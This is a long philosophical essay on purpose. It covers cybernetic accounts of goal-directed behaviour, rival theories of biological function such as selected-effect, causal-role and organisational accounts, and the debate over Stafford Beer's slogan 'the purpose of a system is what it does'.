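The philosopher Richard Taylor argued in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that the 1943 definitions were too broad. He pointed out that a perfectly static object exhibits "behaviour" under these definitions if the things around it are moving. He also noted that the 1943 paper never defines "correlation", and took it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relation. On that reading, a thing needs very little to have a goal. For example, a clock eventually runs down, and its hands then keep a definite position relative to the wall. If this is a final condition of the right kind, the clock was purposeful.

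Taylor also doubted that we can identify the goal of a lifeless thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo that hits a ship has also reached a certain latitude, used up some fuel and made a loud noise, and we may call hitting the ship its goal only because we know what navies use torpedoes for.

Feedback helps identify the torpedo's target. The torpedo turns when the ship turns but does nothing to keep to a latitude, which suggests that its target is the ship and not the latitude. But this test can't distinguish the ship from the sound of the ship. In 1943 Allied escorts began towing noisemakers to draw off German torpedoes that homed on sound. A torpedo that blew up a noisemaker had reduced its error to zero, and it counted as a miss only because the German navy wanted it to hit a ship. The same problem arises with the miscalibrated thermostat and the room.

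In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) complained that Taylor objected to nearly everything in the article and offered no account of purpose himself. In a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* uses as an epigraph, they imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis if a mechanism were steering instead of a human.

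Whether a driver or a mechanism is steering the car may not matter if we only want to predict where it will go, and the man should jump out of the way in either case. But it matters a good deal to how we can criticise what happened. The instrumental requirement applies to the driver but not to a steering mechanism. We would also blame the driver for the attempt, whereas with a mechanism we would look for whoever built or installed it.

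In a rejoinder the same year, Taylor conceded that the reply had cleared up some difficulties and that he should have given his own view. In his view, behaviour is purposeful only if the agent desires something and believes that the behaviour will help to bring it about. Neither the desire nor the belief has to be conscious. If a chair collapses under a man, we can say that he believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

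Taylor presented neither his own idea nor his opponents' as new. He credited his own to C. J. Ducasse, who had argued in *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology* (1926) that keeping an equilibrium is not in itself purposive, and that we bring in our own interest when we call it an "end". He remarked that Perry, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), had reviewed a thesis virtually identical to the cyberneticians', with thermostats and steam-engine governors among the examples.

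One advantage of Taylor's account is that it allows for people pursuing things that don't exist. Other accounts have difficulty with this, which philosophers call the problem of the missing goal-object. For example, explorers spent decades looking for El Dorado, but they can't have been correcting their course by signals from a golden city that didn't exist.

The dispute is partly verbal, since Taylor was defending the intention sense of "purpose" and his opponents had defined a different one. The remaining question is whether a thing without beliefs can have a goal of its own. Nahas thinks the 1943 account fails because it models organisms on artefacts, and so leaves out the agent to whom a goal must belong. But Nahas counts organisms in general as agents because they pursue a way of life, a less demanding condition than Taylor's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that explicitly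 cybernetic accounts of biological purpose have fallen out of favour, although some theories of organisms as self-maintaining systems build on them.

### The ball in the bowl

A ball released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, and if someone flicks it up the side it comes back. This is awkward for anyone who wants to recognise goals from behaviour, because the ball has both of the features that usually serve as signs of one. Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, take these features from the theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel:

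- Persistence is a thing's tendency to return to its path after something has pushed it off.
- Plasticity is its tendency to find that path from a variety of starting points.

A homing torpedo shows persistence when it turns back towards its target ship after a current drags it sideways. It shows plasticity because it can find the ship from any point within range of the ship's sound. A ball rolling in a bowl does much the same, but few people would say its goal is to reach the bottom.

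The mathematics of feedback does not exclude the ball. Near the bottom of a smooth bowl, the force pushing it back is roughly:

F = −kx

Here x is the ball's distance from the bottom, and k is a constant that depends on the ball's weight and the bowl's curve. A simple controller pushes with a force of k(r − m), where r is the target and m is the measured value. If r is zero and m is x, the two formulas are the same.

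Under the 1943 definitions, the ball's behaviour is passive because gravity supplies the energy, so it can't be purposeful. But those definitions exclude the soaring bird for the same reason, and a vulture gliding down to a carcass seems to have as much of a goal as one that flaps its wings to get there.

Sommerhoff and Nagel tried a different condition, requiring that the factors that together produce the result be independent of one another. When a gunner tracks an aircraft, the aim of the gun changes with the position of the aircraft. But no law of physics prevents the gun from pointing the wrong way, so the match between them is the gunner's achievement. In cold weather, the blood vessels in a person's skin narrow and the muscles shiver. Either could happen without the other, but the body is organised so that together they keep it warm. In *Teleology and function in non-living nature*,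 Babcock (2023) gives the example of a torpedo, whose jets can act separately. The ball in the bowl has no such independent parts, because its position determines the force on it.

One problem with this condition is that its verdicts can change with what people know about physics. Babcock quotes Nagel's admission that before Newton the swing of a pendulum "might very well have counted as goal-directed", but whether a thing has a goal should not depend on when we ask. It is also unclear what the condition holds fixed. With the wiring in place, the temperature of a room determines whether the heating is on, just as the ball's position determines the force on it. The heating could have stayed off if the wiring had been different, but the ball could also have stayed where it was if the bowl had been flat.

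### Fields

Babcock and McShea accept that the ball is goal-directed. On their field theory, a goal-directed thing is guided by a larger physical structure around it, which they call a field. The torpedo moves through the sound spreading out from the ship, and a bacterium moves through the chemical gradient around its food. Each needs internal machinery to respond, but that machinery holds no information about where the ship or the food is. Persistence and plasticity are hallmarks of goal-directed things on this theory, but do not define them.

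Both features come in degrees, so goal-directedness does too. A falling rock has almost none because it can barely depart from its course. The ball has slightly more, and the torpedo has more still. This removes Nagel's difficulty about dates. Babcock argues that discovering an exact law for how bacteria move towards food would make the movement less mysterious but no less goal-directed. People are a harder case, and in *Recent Research* McShea calls applying the theory to human wants speculative.

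García-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, objects that field theory treats too many physical processes as teleological. The paper separates "terminal" processes, which only run towards greater entropy, as when a cup of coffee cools, from "targeted" processes, which stay away from equilibrium by exploiting the same tendencies. Living things are targeted, and they also generate their own sources of guidance. This distinction gives a reason to exclude the ball, regardless of how much physics anyone knows. The thermostat is harder to classify, because it helps to keep a room warmer than the street but doesn't maintain itself.

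Another difficulty is that a field alone does not determine a goal. The lamp that attracts a moth sends a cockroach under the skirting board, so which way an animal goes depends on how it is built as well as on the light. Babcock and McShea include a moth circling a light bulb among their examples of guidance by a field. Most people would say that something has gone wrong with a moth that circles a bulb until it dies, but neither the light nor the persistence of the circling provides a standard for that judgement.

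### What a loop can fail at

People can agree on the targets of mechanisms with a sensor and a reference value more easily than on the aims of a legislature. An engineer with a circuit diagram and a candle to warm the sensor can usually find out what a thermostat is holding steady. She can also tell the target from the side effects. A car's cruise control keeps the speed at 65 miles an hour by varying the fuel supply, so a hill or a headwind changes how much fuel the car burns but hardly changes the speed. Fuel consumption is a side effect because the loop does nothing to restore it.

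A loop can also have a target without reaching it. On a freezing night, a small boiler may run without a break while the room stays at 14 degrees. A loop may also miss its target by overcorrecting. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light, turns too far, swings back even further and finally misses. They compare it to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

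Other common faults don't count as failures on this definition. If the sensor drifts, the loop still reaches its target even though the house is cold. If the wire is cut, there is no longer a loop, so the thermostat has no target to miss, just as Cummins's heart with a hole in it has no function to fail at. To call the thermostat broken, we have to bring in what somebody made or bought it to do.

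A target supports a standard-relative "ought". When a thermostat reads 14 and its target is 20, the heating ought to be on. In the same sense, it ought to be on even if the house is empty until spring and heating it only wastes gas.

A living body has no maker or buyer to appeal to. In a fever, the brain raises the target for body temperature, and shivering helps bring the body up to, say, 39 degrees. In heatstroke, the target stays near 37 and the body can't keep its temperature that low. On the feedback account, heatstroke is a failure and fever is a success. A doctor may well agree, because fever can help fight an infection, but that judgment is about what regulating temperature does for the body, which can't be inferred from the gap between actual and target temperature.

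## Purpose as biological function

Biologists judge an organism's parts and traits by what they do for it, and call these effects functions. They say, for example, that the heart's function is to pump blood and the sickle-cell gene's is to protect people from malaria. Nobody has to intend a function, and it need not involve feedback, since a tooth has a function without using feedback. William Harvey wrote in 1628 that the heart's chief function is to drive blood through the arteries. Biologists still agree, but philosophers disagree about what makes this the heart's function.

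### Why the heart is there

One answer is that pumping explains why animals have hearts. Larry Wright proposed a version of this in 1973, and Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, describes much of the later literature as refining it. On Wright's definition, the function of X is Z if and only if:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but they aren't there because of the noise. So Wright's definition separates a function from a side effect without mentioning a designer. He also meant it to cover tools. A kettle is in the kitchen because it boils water, and the water boils because the kettle is there.

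This breadth made the definition easy to attack. Boorse (1976), in *Wright on Functions*, gave counterexamples in which something persists because of an effect that nobody would call its function:

- A scientist sees that a rubber hose carrying chlorine gas has sprung a leak, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas.
- A man is so overweight that he doesn't exercise, and because he doesn't exercise he stays overweight.
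- A hornet in a woodshed frightens the farmer who would otherwise come in and kill it.

By Wright's definition, the leak is for releasing gas, the man's obesity is for preventing exercise, and the hornet is for frightening the farmer.

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, objected that Wright's account relies on a sense of "because" that needs explaining as much as "function" does. In this sense, the heart is there because it pumps and not because it thumps. Cummins also described a case in which a thing's function doesn't explain why it is there. A piece of a ruined building falls on a mosaic and sticks upright, and for centuries the local people use its shadow to tell the time. Telling the time may well be the piece's function by now, but the piece is there because the building collapsed.

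### What the heart contributes

Cummins concluded that we should stop using functions to explain why parts exist, and use them to explain what the whole system can do. His model is an assembly line. We explain how a factory makes cars by dividing the work into simpler tasks and saying who does each. A worker's function is whichever of their abilities the explanation mentions. An ability that doesn't help explain how the factory makes cars, such as whistling, isn't a function.

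In slightly simplified form, let A be an analysis of how a system S is able to do W. Relative to A, the function of part X in S is to do Z if and only if:

1. X is able to do Z in S.
2. A explains S's ability to do W appropriately and adequately, and does so partly by citing X's ability to do Z.

In the causal role sense of function, the heart's function is to pump, relative to an analysis of how the body moves oxygen, food and waste around. This doesn't depend on how the heart evolved. Cummins imagines that flying stops helping pigeons survive, perhaps because they have no predators and plenty of food nearby. He thinks we would still say their wings are for flying, since flight would still need explaining.

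A function of this kind is always relative to some ability of the whole, and a body has many abilities. For example, the sounds made by each part of the circulatory system combine into the body's characteristic "circulatory noise", and the heart gives that noise its rhythm. The heart could therefore seem to be for making a rhythmic noise.

Cummins replies that some analyses are hardly worth giving. An analysis is more interesting when the parts' abilities are simpler than the ability of the whole, when they differ from it in kind, and when a lot depends on how the parts are organised. Explaining a noise as a sum of smaller noises does badly on all three criteria. But he admits that how well an analysis meets them is a matter of degree, which "may be philosophically disappointing". Analyses of some unwelcome abilities also meet them easily. A tumour's ability to grow depends on an intricate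 division of labour, in which new blood vessels have the function of feeding it.

### Selection

The selected-effect theory returns to Wright's question, but says which "because" it means. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defines a trait's proper function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. In the fuller version that Buller quotes from her work, part X of an organism has the proper function of doing Z if and only if:

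1. Earlier parts of the same type did Z, and this added to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors, meaning their success in passing on genes, including through relatives.
2. This contribution caused natural selection to favour the genotype that produces X.

Ruth Millikan's theory is wider, covering words and customs as well as hearts. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) defines a proper function, roughly, as one that a thing has if it is a copy of earlier things that performed the function and exists partly because they did. A thing can also get a function from whatever produced it. A new antibody has no ancestors that fought the virus it targets, but the immune system that made it has a long history of making antibodies to fight infections.

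Boorse's cases are no longer counterexamples, because the leak in the hose is not a copy of earlier leaks that spread by releasing gas, and the man's obesity is not a trait that spread among his ancestors by keeping them inactive.

Cummins thought that appeals to selection rest on a mistake. An animal has a heart because its genes specify one, and genes don't mutate in order to be useful. He wrote that selection "cannot alter a plan, but it can trim the set", so it explains why animals with hearts are common and not why any particular animal has a heart. Many defenders of the selected-effect theory can accept this, because they want to explain why a trait is present in a population. Neander has also argued that selection affects which complex organs ever come into existence. If it makes a simple eye common, the next useful mutation can occur in many more animals.

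Another objection is that Harvey knew nothing about natural selection, so he can't have been referring to it when he talked about functions. Millikan replies that the theory isn't an analysis of what people have in mind. It resembles the discovery that water is H₂O. People talked about water for thousands of years without knowing any chemistry. Neander thinks that analysing concepts is worthwhile, but that the relevant concept is that of present-day biologists, who know about selection. Both replies seem adequate. Millikan's is close to Carnap's explication, since it keeps most of the old uses of "function" and gives up some for the sake of a better theory.

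### Self-maintenance

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, object that on the selected-effect theory, knowing a part's function gives us no information about the organism that currently has it. They want a theory on which a part's function both explains why the part is there and describes what it is doing now.

Their starting point is a candle flame. The flame melts and vaporises wax, draws in oxygen and keeps the temperature high enough for burning to continue. It therefore helps to maintain the conditions that it needs in order to exist. They call this circular dependence organisational closure. A living body has it too, but the body also builds distinct parts that help to maintain it in different ways, and a flame does not. On their theory, a trait T of a system S has a function if and only if:

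1. T contributes to maintaining the organisation of S.
2. S produces and maintains T, under constraints that this organisation exerts.
3. S is organisationally differentiated, meaning that it produces distinct structures that each contribute to its maintenance in their own way.

The heart keeps the body alive by pumping blood, and the body grows and nourishes the heart. This is the circular relation Wright described, but it holds within a single body and doesn't depend on ancestors. The man's obesity fails the first condition because it helps maintain itself but not him.

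### Five cases

The table applies the four theories to the same cases. The swamp heart comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact copy of a living man. The copy's heart beats like anyone else's, but the copy has no ancestors and nobody made it.

| Case | Wright's definition | Causal role | Selected effect | Organisational |
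|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart pumping blood | Function | Function, relative to an analysis of circulation | Function | Function |
| Heart making noise | No function | Function only in a trivial analysis | No function | No function in ordinary cases |
| Nose holding up glasses | No function | Function, relative to an analysis of how the wearer sees | No function | Function only if the glasses help keep the wearer alive |
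| Heart with a hole in its septum | Unclear | Lacks the function of adequate circulation, so doesn't malfunction | Keeps the function and malfunctions | Keeps the function and performs it badly |
| Swamp heart pumping blood | No function at first, function later | Function | No function | No function at first, function later |

On every theory, pumping is a function of the heart. The heart's noise is slightly harder to rule out, because it can help keep a patient alive when a doctor hears a murmur and refers the patient to a surgeon. On the selected-effect theory, the noise still isn't a function, because this effect played no part in the evolution of hearts. A defender of the organisational theory would have to exclude the noise by arguing that the doctor and surgeon are outside the relevant organisation.

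Glasses raise the same difficulty more sharply. Noses existed long before glasses, so they are not there because they hold glasses up, and natural selection did not favour them for it. For Wright, Millikan and Neander, then, holding up glasses is not a function of the nose. But a good explanation of how a short-sighted woman reads a road sign will mention the lenses, the frame and the nose that holds the frame in front of her eyes. What each of these does is much simpler than reading and quite unlike it, so by Cummins's standards the explanation is a good one and the nose has a function in it. And if she would walk into traffic without her glasses, her nose helps keep her alive, and her body produces and maintains the nose, which seems to meet all three organisational conditions. Of the three newer theories, only the selected-effect theory cleanly separates functions from lucky uses.

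A hole in the septum, the wall between the two sides of the heart, lets blood leak from one side to the other. If the heart can't circulate enough blood, then doing so isn't its function on Cummins's theory, though circulating a little may be. On the selected-effect theory, it has the full function because of what hearts did in earlier generations. Wright's definition is hard to apply. On a literal reading, this heart lacks the function because adequate circulation isn't a consequence of its being there. The definition could instead apply to hearts in general, but it doesn't explain how a defective heart gets its function from what hearts in general do.

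On the organisational theory, a damaged heart that keeps its owner alive still contributes, but less than the body's organisation requires. A dead kidney is a harder case. Mossio and colleagues say that a body can sometimes make up for a broken part by moving to a different "regime of self-maintenance" that does not need that part. The body of a person with one working kidney seems to have done this. The dead kidney then contributes nothing to the present regime, so it is hard to see how it can still have a function that it fails to perform.

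The swamp heart shows most clearly how the theories differ. It pumps, so it has a causal role from the start. When the lightning struck, its pumping didn't explain why it was there. Ten minutes later it does, because the heart would have died with the rest of the body if it had stopped, and that is enough for a function on Wright's theory. The organisational theory also requires the body to both produce and maintain the heart. At first the body has done neither, but it soon begins to replace the heart's proteins, and after some months it will have made much of the heart itself.

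Millikan accepts that the swamp heart has no function, and compares it to fool's gold. The heart has all the outward marks of purpose, which in the real world reliably show that a thing has the right history, but it lacks the history that purpose requires. She adds that nothing about the swamp man could be defective, because he falls under no norms. This is hard to believe if his heart stops and a doctor tries to restart it. The doctor would use the same textbook as for anybody else and would say that something had gone wrong.

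The case is too far-fetched to count for much against a theory of real organisms, but it shows that the selected-effect theory bases its standard on past selection. The doctor wants the heart to pump because the man will otherwise die, whereas according to the theory, the heart is supposed to pump because pumping is how earlier hearts came to be reproduced.

### Can a heart that cannot pump malfunction?

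Defenders of the selected-effect theory usually present its ability to account for malfunction as its main advantage. Millikan points out that a can opener may be unable to open cans, and that most mating displays may fail. We still group these things by what they are for. If a function were only a present ability, a thing that lacked the ability would also lack the function, so we could not call it defective.

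The philosopher Paul Davies argues that the theory doesn't have this advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his objection, which we can set out in steps:

1. A part malfunctions only if it belongs to a type that has a function and it cannot perform that function.
2. On the selected-effect theory, function defines the type, so a part is a heart only if it can do what selection favoured hearts for doing.
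3. A heart with a large enough hole in its septum can't do this.
4. So, by 2 and 3, it doesn't belong to the type.
5. So, by 1 and 4, it doesn't malfunction.

The argument is valid, and its third premise is true of some patients. Anyone who wants to keep the concept of malfunction therefore has to reject one of the other two premises. The first is close to a definition of malfunction, so the second is the one to reject.

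Ema Sullivan-Bissett replied in 2017 by adding a structural condition to how the theory sorts parts into types. Something then counts as a heart partly because of its structure, such as its chambers, its valves and how they connect to the blood vessels. The type still has its function because of what past hearts did. A heart with a hole in it is similar enough in structure to other hearts to belong to the type, so it has the function of pumping even though it fails to perform it.

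Millikan had doubted that likeness could determine which things belong to a functional kind. A piece of driftwood may look exactly like an oar without being one, and she thought it absurd to ask which properties a broken can opener must share with working ones. In her own theory, a diseased heart counts as a heart because it descends, through copying, from other hearts. But descent alone isn't enough, because two of the small bones in the human ear descend from bones that formed the jaw joint in our reptile-like ancestors, and nobody would call them malfunctioning jaws. It therefore makes sense to require both descent, which excludes the driftwood, and similar structure, which excludes the ear bones.

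This answers Davies's argument but leaves some vagueness, because the structural condition gives no exact cut-off for what counts as a heart. If a surgeon finds a lump of beating muscle with no chambers where a heart should be, it is unclear whether the lump is a very bad heart or not a heart at all. If it is not a heart, we could still say that the body has failed to make one, which is a malfunction of whatever should have built it.

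Davies and Arno Wouters also deny that biologists need the notion of malfunction. Cummins agrees, and he deliberately leaves it out of his theory. He allows that we can say a device's function is to prevent accidents even if it can't prevent any, but he thinks this reports someone's intention and has no place in the kind of analysis that scientists give. Sullivan-Bissett replies that even if biologists can do without malfunction, philosophers who explain the mind in terms of functions can't. They want to say, for example, that a false belief is one that fails to do what beliefs are for. Anyone who wants to infer from a heart's function that the heart is defective needs the notion too.

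### Who says that survival matters?

Even if the damaged heart has the function of pumping, and so ought to pump, one can still ask what sort of "ought" this is. Mossio and colleagues say that a living system "must" behave in certain ways because it would otherwise cease to exist, and that its conditions of existence are therefore the norms of its own activity.

A candle flame must stay hot or it will go out. Defenders of the organizational account accept that closure, in which a process helps maintain the conditions it depends on, is enough for norms. On their view, flames lack functions only because they have no distinct parts to bear them. But then a forest fire has norms too, and it meets them by drawing in fresh air. Nobody thinks that a fire that dies down in the rain has done anything wrong. The "must" describes what the fire needs to continue, and it supports criticism only if we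 assume that the fire should continue.

Holt (2020), in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, objects that an earlier organisational theory by Peter McLaughlin depends on a value judgement, that persistence is the only good and the only goal of a living system. William James made a similar complaint in 1890, in a passage that Bauer (2007) quotes in *Normativity without Artifice*. According to James, we talk as if survival were an "actual should-be" that presides over an animal and judges what it does. In physical terms, he argued, we can say only that the animal will survive if its organs behave in a certain way. Whether that behaviour is useful or harmful depends on some intelligence that cares about the result.

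Bauer applies this objection to selection too. Some lineages die out and others don't, but it isn't obvious that the survivors have met a standard. Davies draws the strongest conclusion, that intentions fix the functions of artefacts but "nothing fixes the functions of natural systems".

Davies goes too far if he means that there are no facts to appeal to. Pumping helped hearts to spread and thumping did not, and a biologist can assess a heart against that fact. But this supports only a standard-relative "ought". A newly hatched cuckoo uses a hollow in its back to tip its foster parents' eggs out of the nest. A chick whose back is too misshapen to do this is malfunctioning, and it ought to be able to throw the eggs out in the same sense that a heart ought to pump. Its foster parents, a pair of warblers, have no reason to regret the malfunction. Whether a function ever gives anyone a reason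 to act is a separate question.

The emphasis on survival also causes problems within biology. Many salmon die after they spawn, so their sex organs work against their own survival. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, respond by treating parents and offspring as parts of one organisation that maintains itself over time. Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez object that this makes functions depend on ancestors again, so the theory becomes a version of the historical one it was supposed to replace. Holt adds the case of programmed cell death. While a hand is forming in the womb, the cells between the fingers destroy themselves, and she argues that the organisational theory doesn't allow the machinery they use to do this to have a function. She proposes that traits can have functions that benefit other systems of the same type. The selected-effect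 theory already covers both cases, since spawning and separate fingers helped ancestors leave descendants.

### When selection is complicated

The selected-effect theory draws on a simple account of evolution in which a trait did something useful, its bearers had more offspring, and the trait spread. Christie and colleagues argued in 2022 that much of evolution doesn't work this way. One of their main examples is frequency-dependent selection, where a trait helps when rare and harms when common.

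Some fish in Lake Tanganyika live by biting scales off other fish. Their mouths twist to the left or to the right, so each of them attacks mainly one flank of its prey. The prey seem to guard whichever flank suffers more attacks, which gives the rarer kind of biter an advantage. In a simple model, if p is the proportion of left-mouthed fish, then their advantage over right-mouthed fish is:

advantage = s(1 − 2p)

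Here s is a positive number that measures the strength of the effect. The advantage of left-mouthed fish is 0.4s when they make up 30 per cent of the fish, zero at 50 per cent, and −0.4s at 70 per cent.

The left-twisting mouth did the same thing throughout, but selection favoured it in some generations and worked against it in others. It is therefore hard to say that selection favoured it for what it does. Christie and colleagues also mention traits that change the environment which then selects among them. They allow that the selected-effect theory suits some simple cases, but think the complicated ones are so common that philosophers can't base a general theory of function on the simple ones.

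Samir Okasha replied that the problem may be less serious if the process usually settles into a stable equilibrium. The fish population does settle, because when left-mouthed fish fall below half, selection favours them until they are back at half. Their way of biting therefore explains why the population keeps them. The reply is weaker for populations whose numbers cycle without settling.

Justin Garson thinks that Christie and colleagues have mistaken what the theory is meant to explain. People have asked for two thousand years why animals have the parts they have, and a good answer can mention a recent or partial contribution to fitness without being complete. This seems right. "Because it let their ancestors bite scales off one flank" is a true and informative answer about the left-mouthed fish, even though a biologist would need the equation to predict next year's proportions. But a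 partial answer is less useful as a standard, because we learn from it that the mouth is for biting but not whether a population with fewer left-mouthed fish would be worse in any respect.

It is also unclear how far back in a trait's history to look for its function. Feathers may have spread at first because they attracted mates, then because they kept animals warm, and later because they were good for flying. If any past selection counts, a flight feather is still for display. Godfrey-Smith proposed that only recent selection counts, and Paul Griffiths that only the last period that mattered in the trait's evolution does. Critics such as Wouters and Davies doubt that either proposal draws a clear line. So two biologists who know the whole history of a feather could still disagree about whether it has lost an old function, although they would rarely disagree about a heart.

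### One concept or several

Many philosophers respond to these disputes with pluralism, the view that biologists use "function" for at least two things, a selected effect when they explain why a trait exists and a causal role when they explain how an organism works. Millikan and Godfrey-Smith are both pluralists. Millikan finds Cummins's definition illuminating, but thinks it explains what it is to function *as* something, not what it is to have a purpose. Clouds function as rain-makers in the water cycle, she says, but they aren't for anything. In a later paper, she also places exaptations among the causal roles. Exaptations are useful features that evolved for some other reason or for no reason. Feathers, for example, were useful for flight before selection had shaped them for it.

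Ron Amundson and George Lauder give a practical reason for keeping the causal-role concept of function. A palaeontologist can often work out from a fossil jaw how the animal chewed, but usually can't find out which rivals its ancestors outcompeted, or why. If "function" always meant a selected effect, she could say very little about the jaw's function. Pluralists can agree without giving up the selected-effect concept, since neither concept has to be useful in every branch of biology.

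Griffiths and Philip Kitcher have tried to reunite the concepts by suggesting that selected effects are a special case of causal roles, in which the ability we are analysing is the organism's fitness. This explains why the two concepts so often pick out the same effect, but they still differ, because a part can contribute to fitness today without having done so in the past, and a defective part may contribute nothing even though its ancestors did.

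Pluralism looks like the better view, because biologists have good reasons to ask both what a trait does within a system (its causal role) and what it was selected for (its selected effect). Pluralism also helps resolve disputes, since two people arguing about whether a nose is for holding up glasses can stop once one explains that she means a causal role in seeing and the other that he means a selected effect. Carnap resolved the confusion over "confirms" in the same way, by distinguishing two senses of the word.

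As with confirmation, the risk is switching concepts partway through an argument. A part's causal role is what it does for the whole, while its selected effect is what it was selected for doing and can fail to do. Someone who establishes a causal role and then calls a part defective for not having it has used the causal-role concept in the premise and the selected-effect concept in the conclusion.

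A region on the underside of the left half of the brain has an important causal role in recognising written words. But writing is only about five thousand years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so natural selection can hardly have favoured the region for reading. Garson has extended the selected-effect theory to cover processes within one lifetime, such as when the brain keeps some connections and loses others because of what they do. On his version, the region can acquire the function of reading in someone who has learned to read, and a stroke can then make it malfunction. A child who has never managed to learn to read has no such history. Unless some older ability is also impaired, such as telling speech sounds apart, neither a causal role nor a selected effect gives us grounds for saying that the child's brain is malfunctioning. The child may badly need help with reading,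 but because of what schools and employers expect.

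## Purpose as what a system does

The British management consultant Stafford Beer thought that people trying to understand an organisation, such as a hospital or a police force, should start from its results rather than its published statements of purpose. His slogan was "the purpose of a system is what it does", which is often shortened to POSIWID. Read literally, it equates a system's purpose with its regular effects, whatever anyone wanted from the system.

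### Beer and the spare parts

In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), Beer describes trying to get his car mended. The manufacturer supplied spare parts by moving them between repair shops, so slowly that other things on the car broke before his local garage could finish the job. Beer supposed that for the company this might be a system for tying up as little money as possible in parts, but for him it was a system for not supplying them. He also concluded that the purpose of the railway network was to discourage him from travelling by rail, because he lived in west Wales, forty miles from a mainline station, and depended on a small diesel train that was noisy with tourists and had no smoking carriage.

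Beer granted that such examples might be absurd, but thought they supported the idea that "purpose is imputed to a system by its observer". Many people now use the slogan to announce the one real purpose behind an official one, which fits badly with this idea. If purposes depend on the observer, the spare-parts system has at least two, and neither is more real than the other. Beer still held this view in *The Viable System Model* (1989), where he recalled that the biggest confusion of his professional life had concerned the purpose of a health system, a question with "as many answers as interests involved".

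He sounded more objective in a 2001 address, published as *What is cybernetics?* (2002), where he called the slogan a "basic dictum" that "stands for bald fact" and a better place to start than assumptions about good intentions. But the bald facts are only that the parts arrive late and that the company has little money tied up in them. Someone still has to choose which of these to call the purpose. Quality Digest quotes Beer's remark that a good observer "will impute the purpose of the system from its actions". An observer who follows this advice knows where to look but still has no way to choose among the actions.

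### The 2025 dispute

In April 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the slogan on Astral Codex Ten. If it were true, he wrote, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, the purpose of the Ukrainian military would be to get stuck in a long stalemate with Russia, and the purpose of the New York bus system would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. He thinks these claims are obviously false. The hospital tries to cure as many people as it can, but cancer is hard to cure. The Ukrainian army is trying to win, but so is the Russian one. The carbon dioxide is a side effect of moving people around. Alexander added that, by the slogan, the purpose of every army that lost a war must have been to lose it.

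He suggested that people who like the slogan try saying "No system has ever failed at its purpose" instead. At least one of them, Anil Dash, had already come close to saying this. His *Systems* (2024) presents "the machine is never broken" as a fundamental insight and recommends assuming that a system's results are precisely what it was designed to produce.

Many readers objected to Alexander's post. In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, he answered them one by one and counted nine different things that they took the slogan to mean. Most of the disagreement concerns five claims, which need different evidence:

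- Observers should start from behaviour. This is good advice if people who do so understand systems better than people who start from mission statements.
- When people tolerate a failure, that is evidence of a hidden aim. This is true if tolerated failures are more common where there is a hidden aim than where there is none.
- The people who run a system accept its known side effects. This is true if they know about an effect, could prevent it and carry on regardless.
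- Incentives explain the results. This is true if the results would change when people were paid or promoted for something else.
- Somebody wants the bad result. This is true only if some person or group intends it.

A hospital could fit the first four descriptions and still have the purpose of curing everyone it can.

### Starting from behaviour

Nelson Elhage, who also wrote about the dispute in 2025, distinguishes a value-neutral reading of the slogan from a blaming one. On the neutral reading, we should analyse what a system actually does rather than what somebody believes or intends it to do. Elhage considers this almost a truism, but a useful one when debugging software, where a programmer may need to check whether part of a program logs the messages it receives or is only supposed to.

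This is sensible advice, but not a theory of purpose. Elhage's question mentions both what the program does and what it is supposed to do, and a programmer finds the bug by comparing the two. If the program's purpose were whatever it did, a missing log entry would not be a bug.

One of Alexander's commenters attributed a stricter rule to Beer: since nobody outside a system can tell which of its behaviour is intended, an observer should treat it as a black box. Alexander accepts this as a method for specialists, but not for everyday reasoning about politics. When President Biden banned Nvidia from sending advanced chips to China, the ban by itself was compatible with a wish to slow down Chinese AI, a grudge against the head of Nvidia, or a wish to save China from buying bad chips. Nobody took the last explanation seriously, because people also knew what Biden had said, who had lobbied him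 and what worried policymakers at the time. Speeches and lobbying are behaviour too, but an observer who uses them is no longer ignoring what people say they are trying to do.

### Predicting a system that fails

Charles Lehman, another commenter, defended a negative form of the slogan that Beer had also used. It holds that there is no point in saying a system's purpose is to do something it constantly fails to do. Alexander replied that attributing such a purpose helps us predict what the system will do next. Iran's intelligence agency, for example, has repeatedly failed to stop Israel from infiltrating its nuclear programme. If we think the agency is trying to stop Israel, we will expect it to question security staff and intercept Israeli messages. Without that hypothesis, we would have no reason to expect these rather than unrelated activities.

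He argued similarly about the hospital. If someone found a cheap and easy way to cure more patients, the hospital would eventually adopt it. If the cure rate were on course to reach 70 per cent and a manager proposed getting Dr Smith drinking again to bring it back down to 66, the hospital would fire the manager. The purpose "cure as many as possible" predicts both responses, unlike "cure 66 per cent".

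The best reply came from readers of Astral Codex Ten who offered better predictions. One suggested that Iranian intelligence is mainly concerned with suppressing dissent at home, protecting its own bureaucracy, containing rival elites and giving jobs to loyalists, and only distantly with Israel. Another doubted that Israel was such a distant concern, since the two countries had been fighting a covert war for years. Even if the first reader's ranking is right, it doesn't support the slogan, because a list of what the agency does would not rank its priorities. The first reader is describing what the agency is trying to do, and disagrees with Alexander only about what that is.

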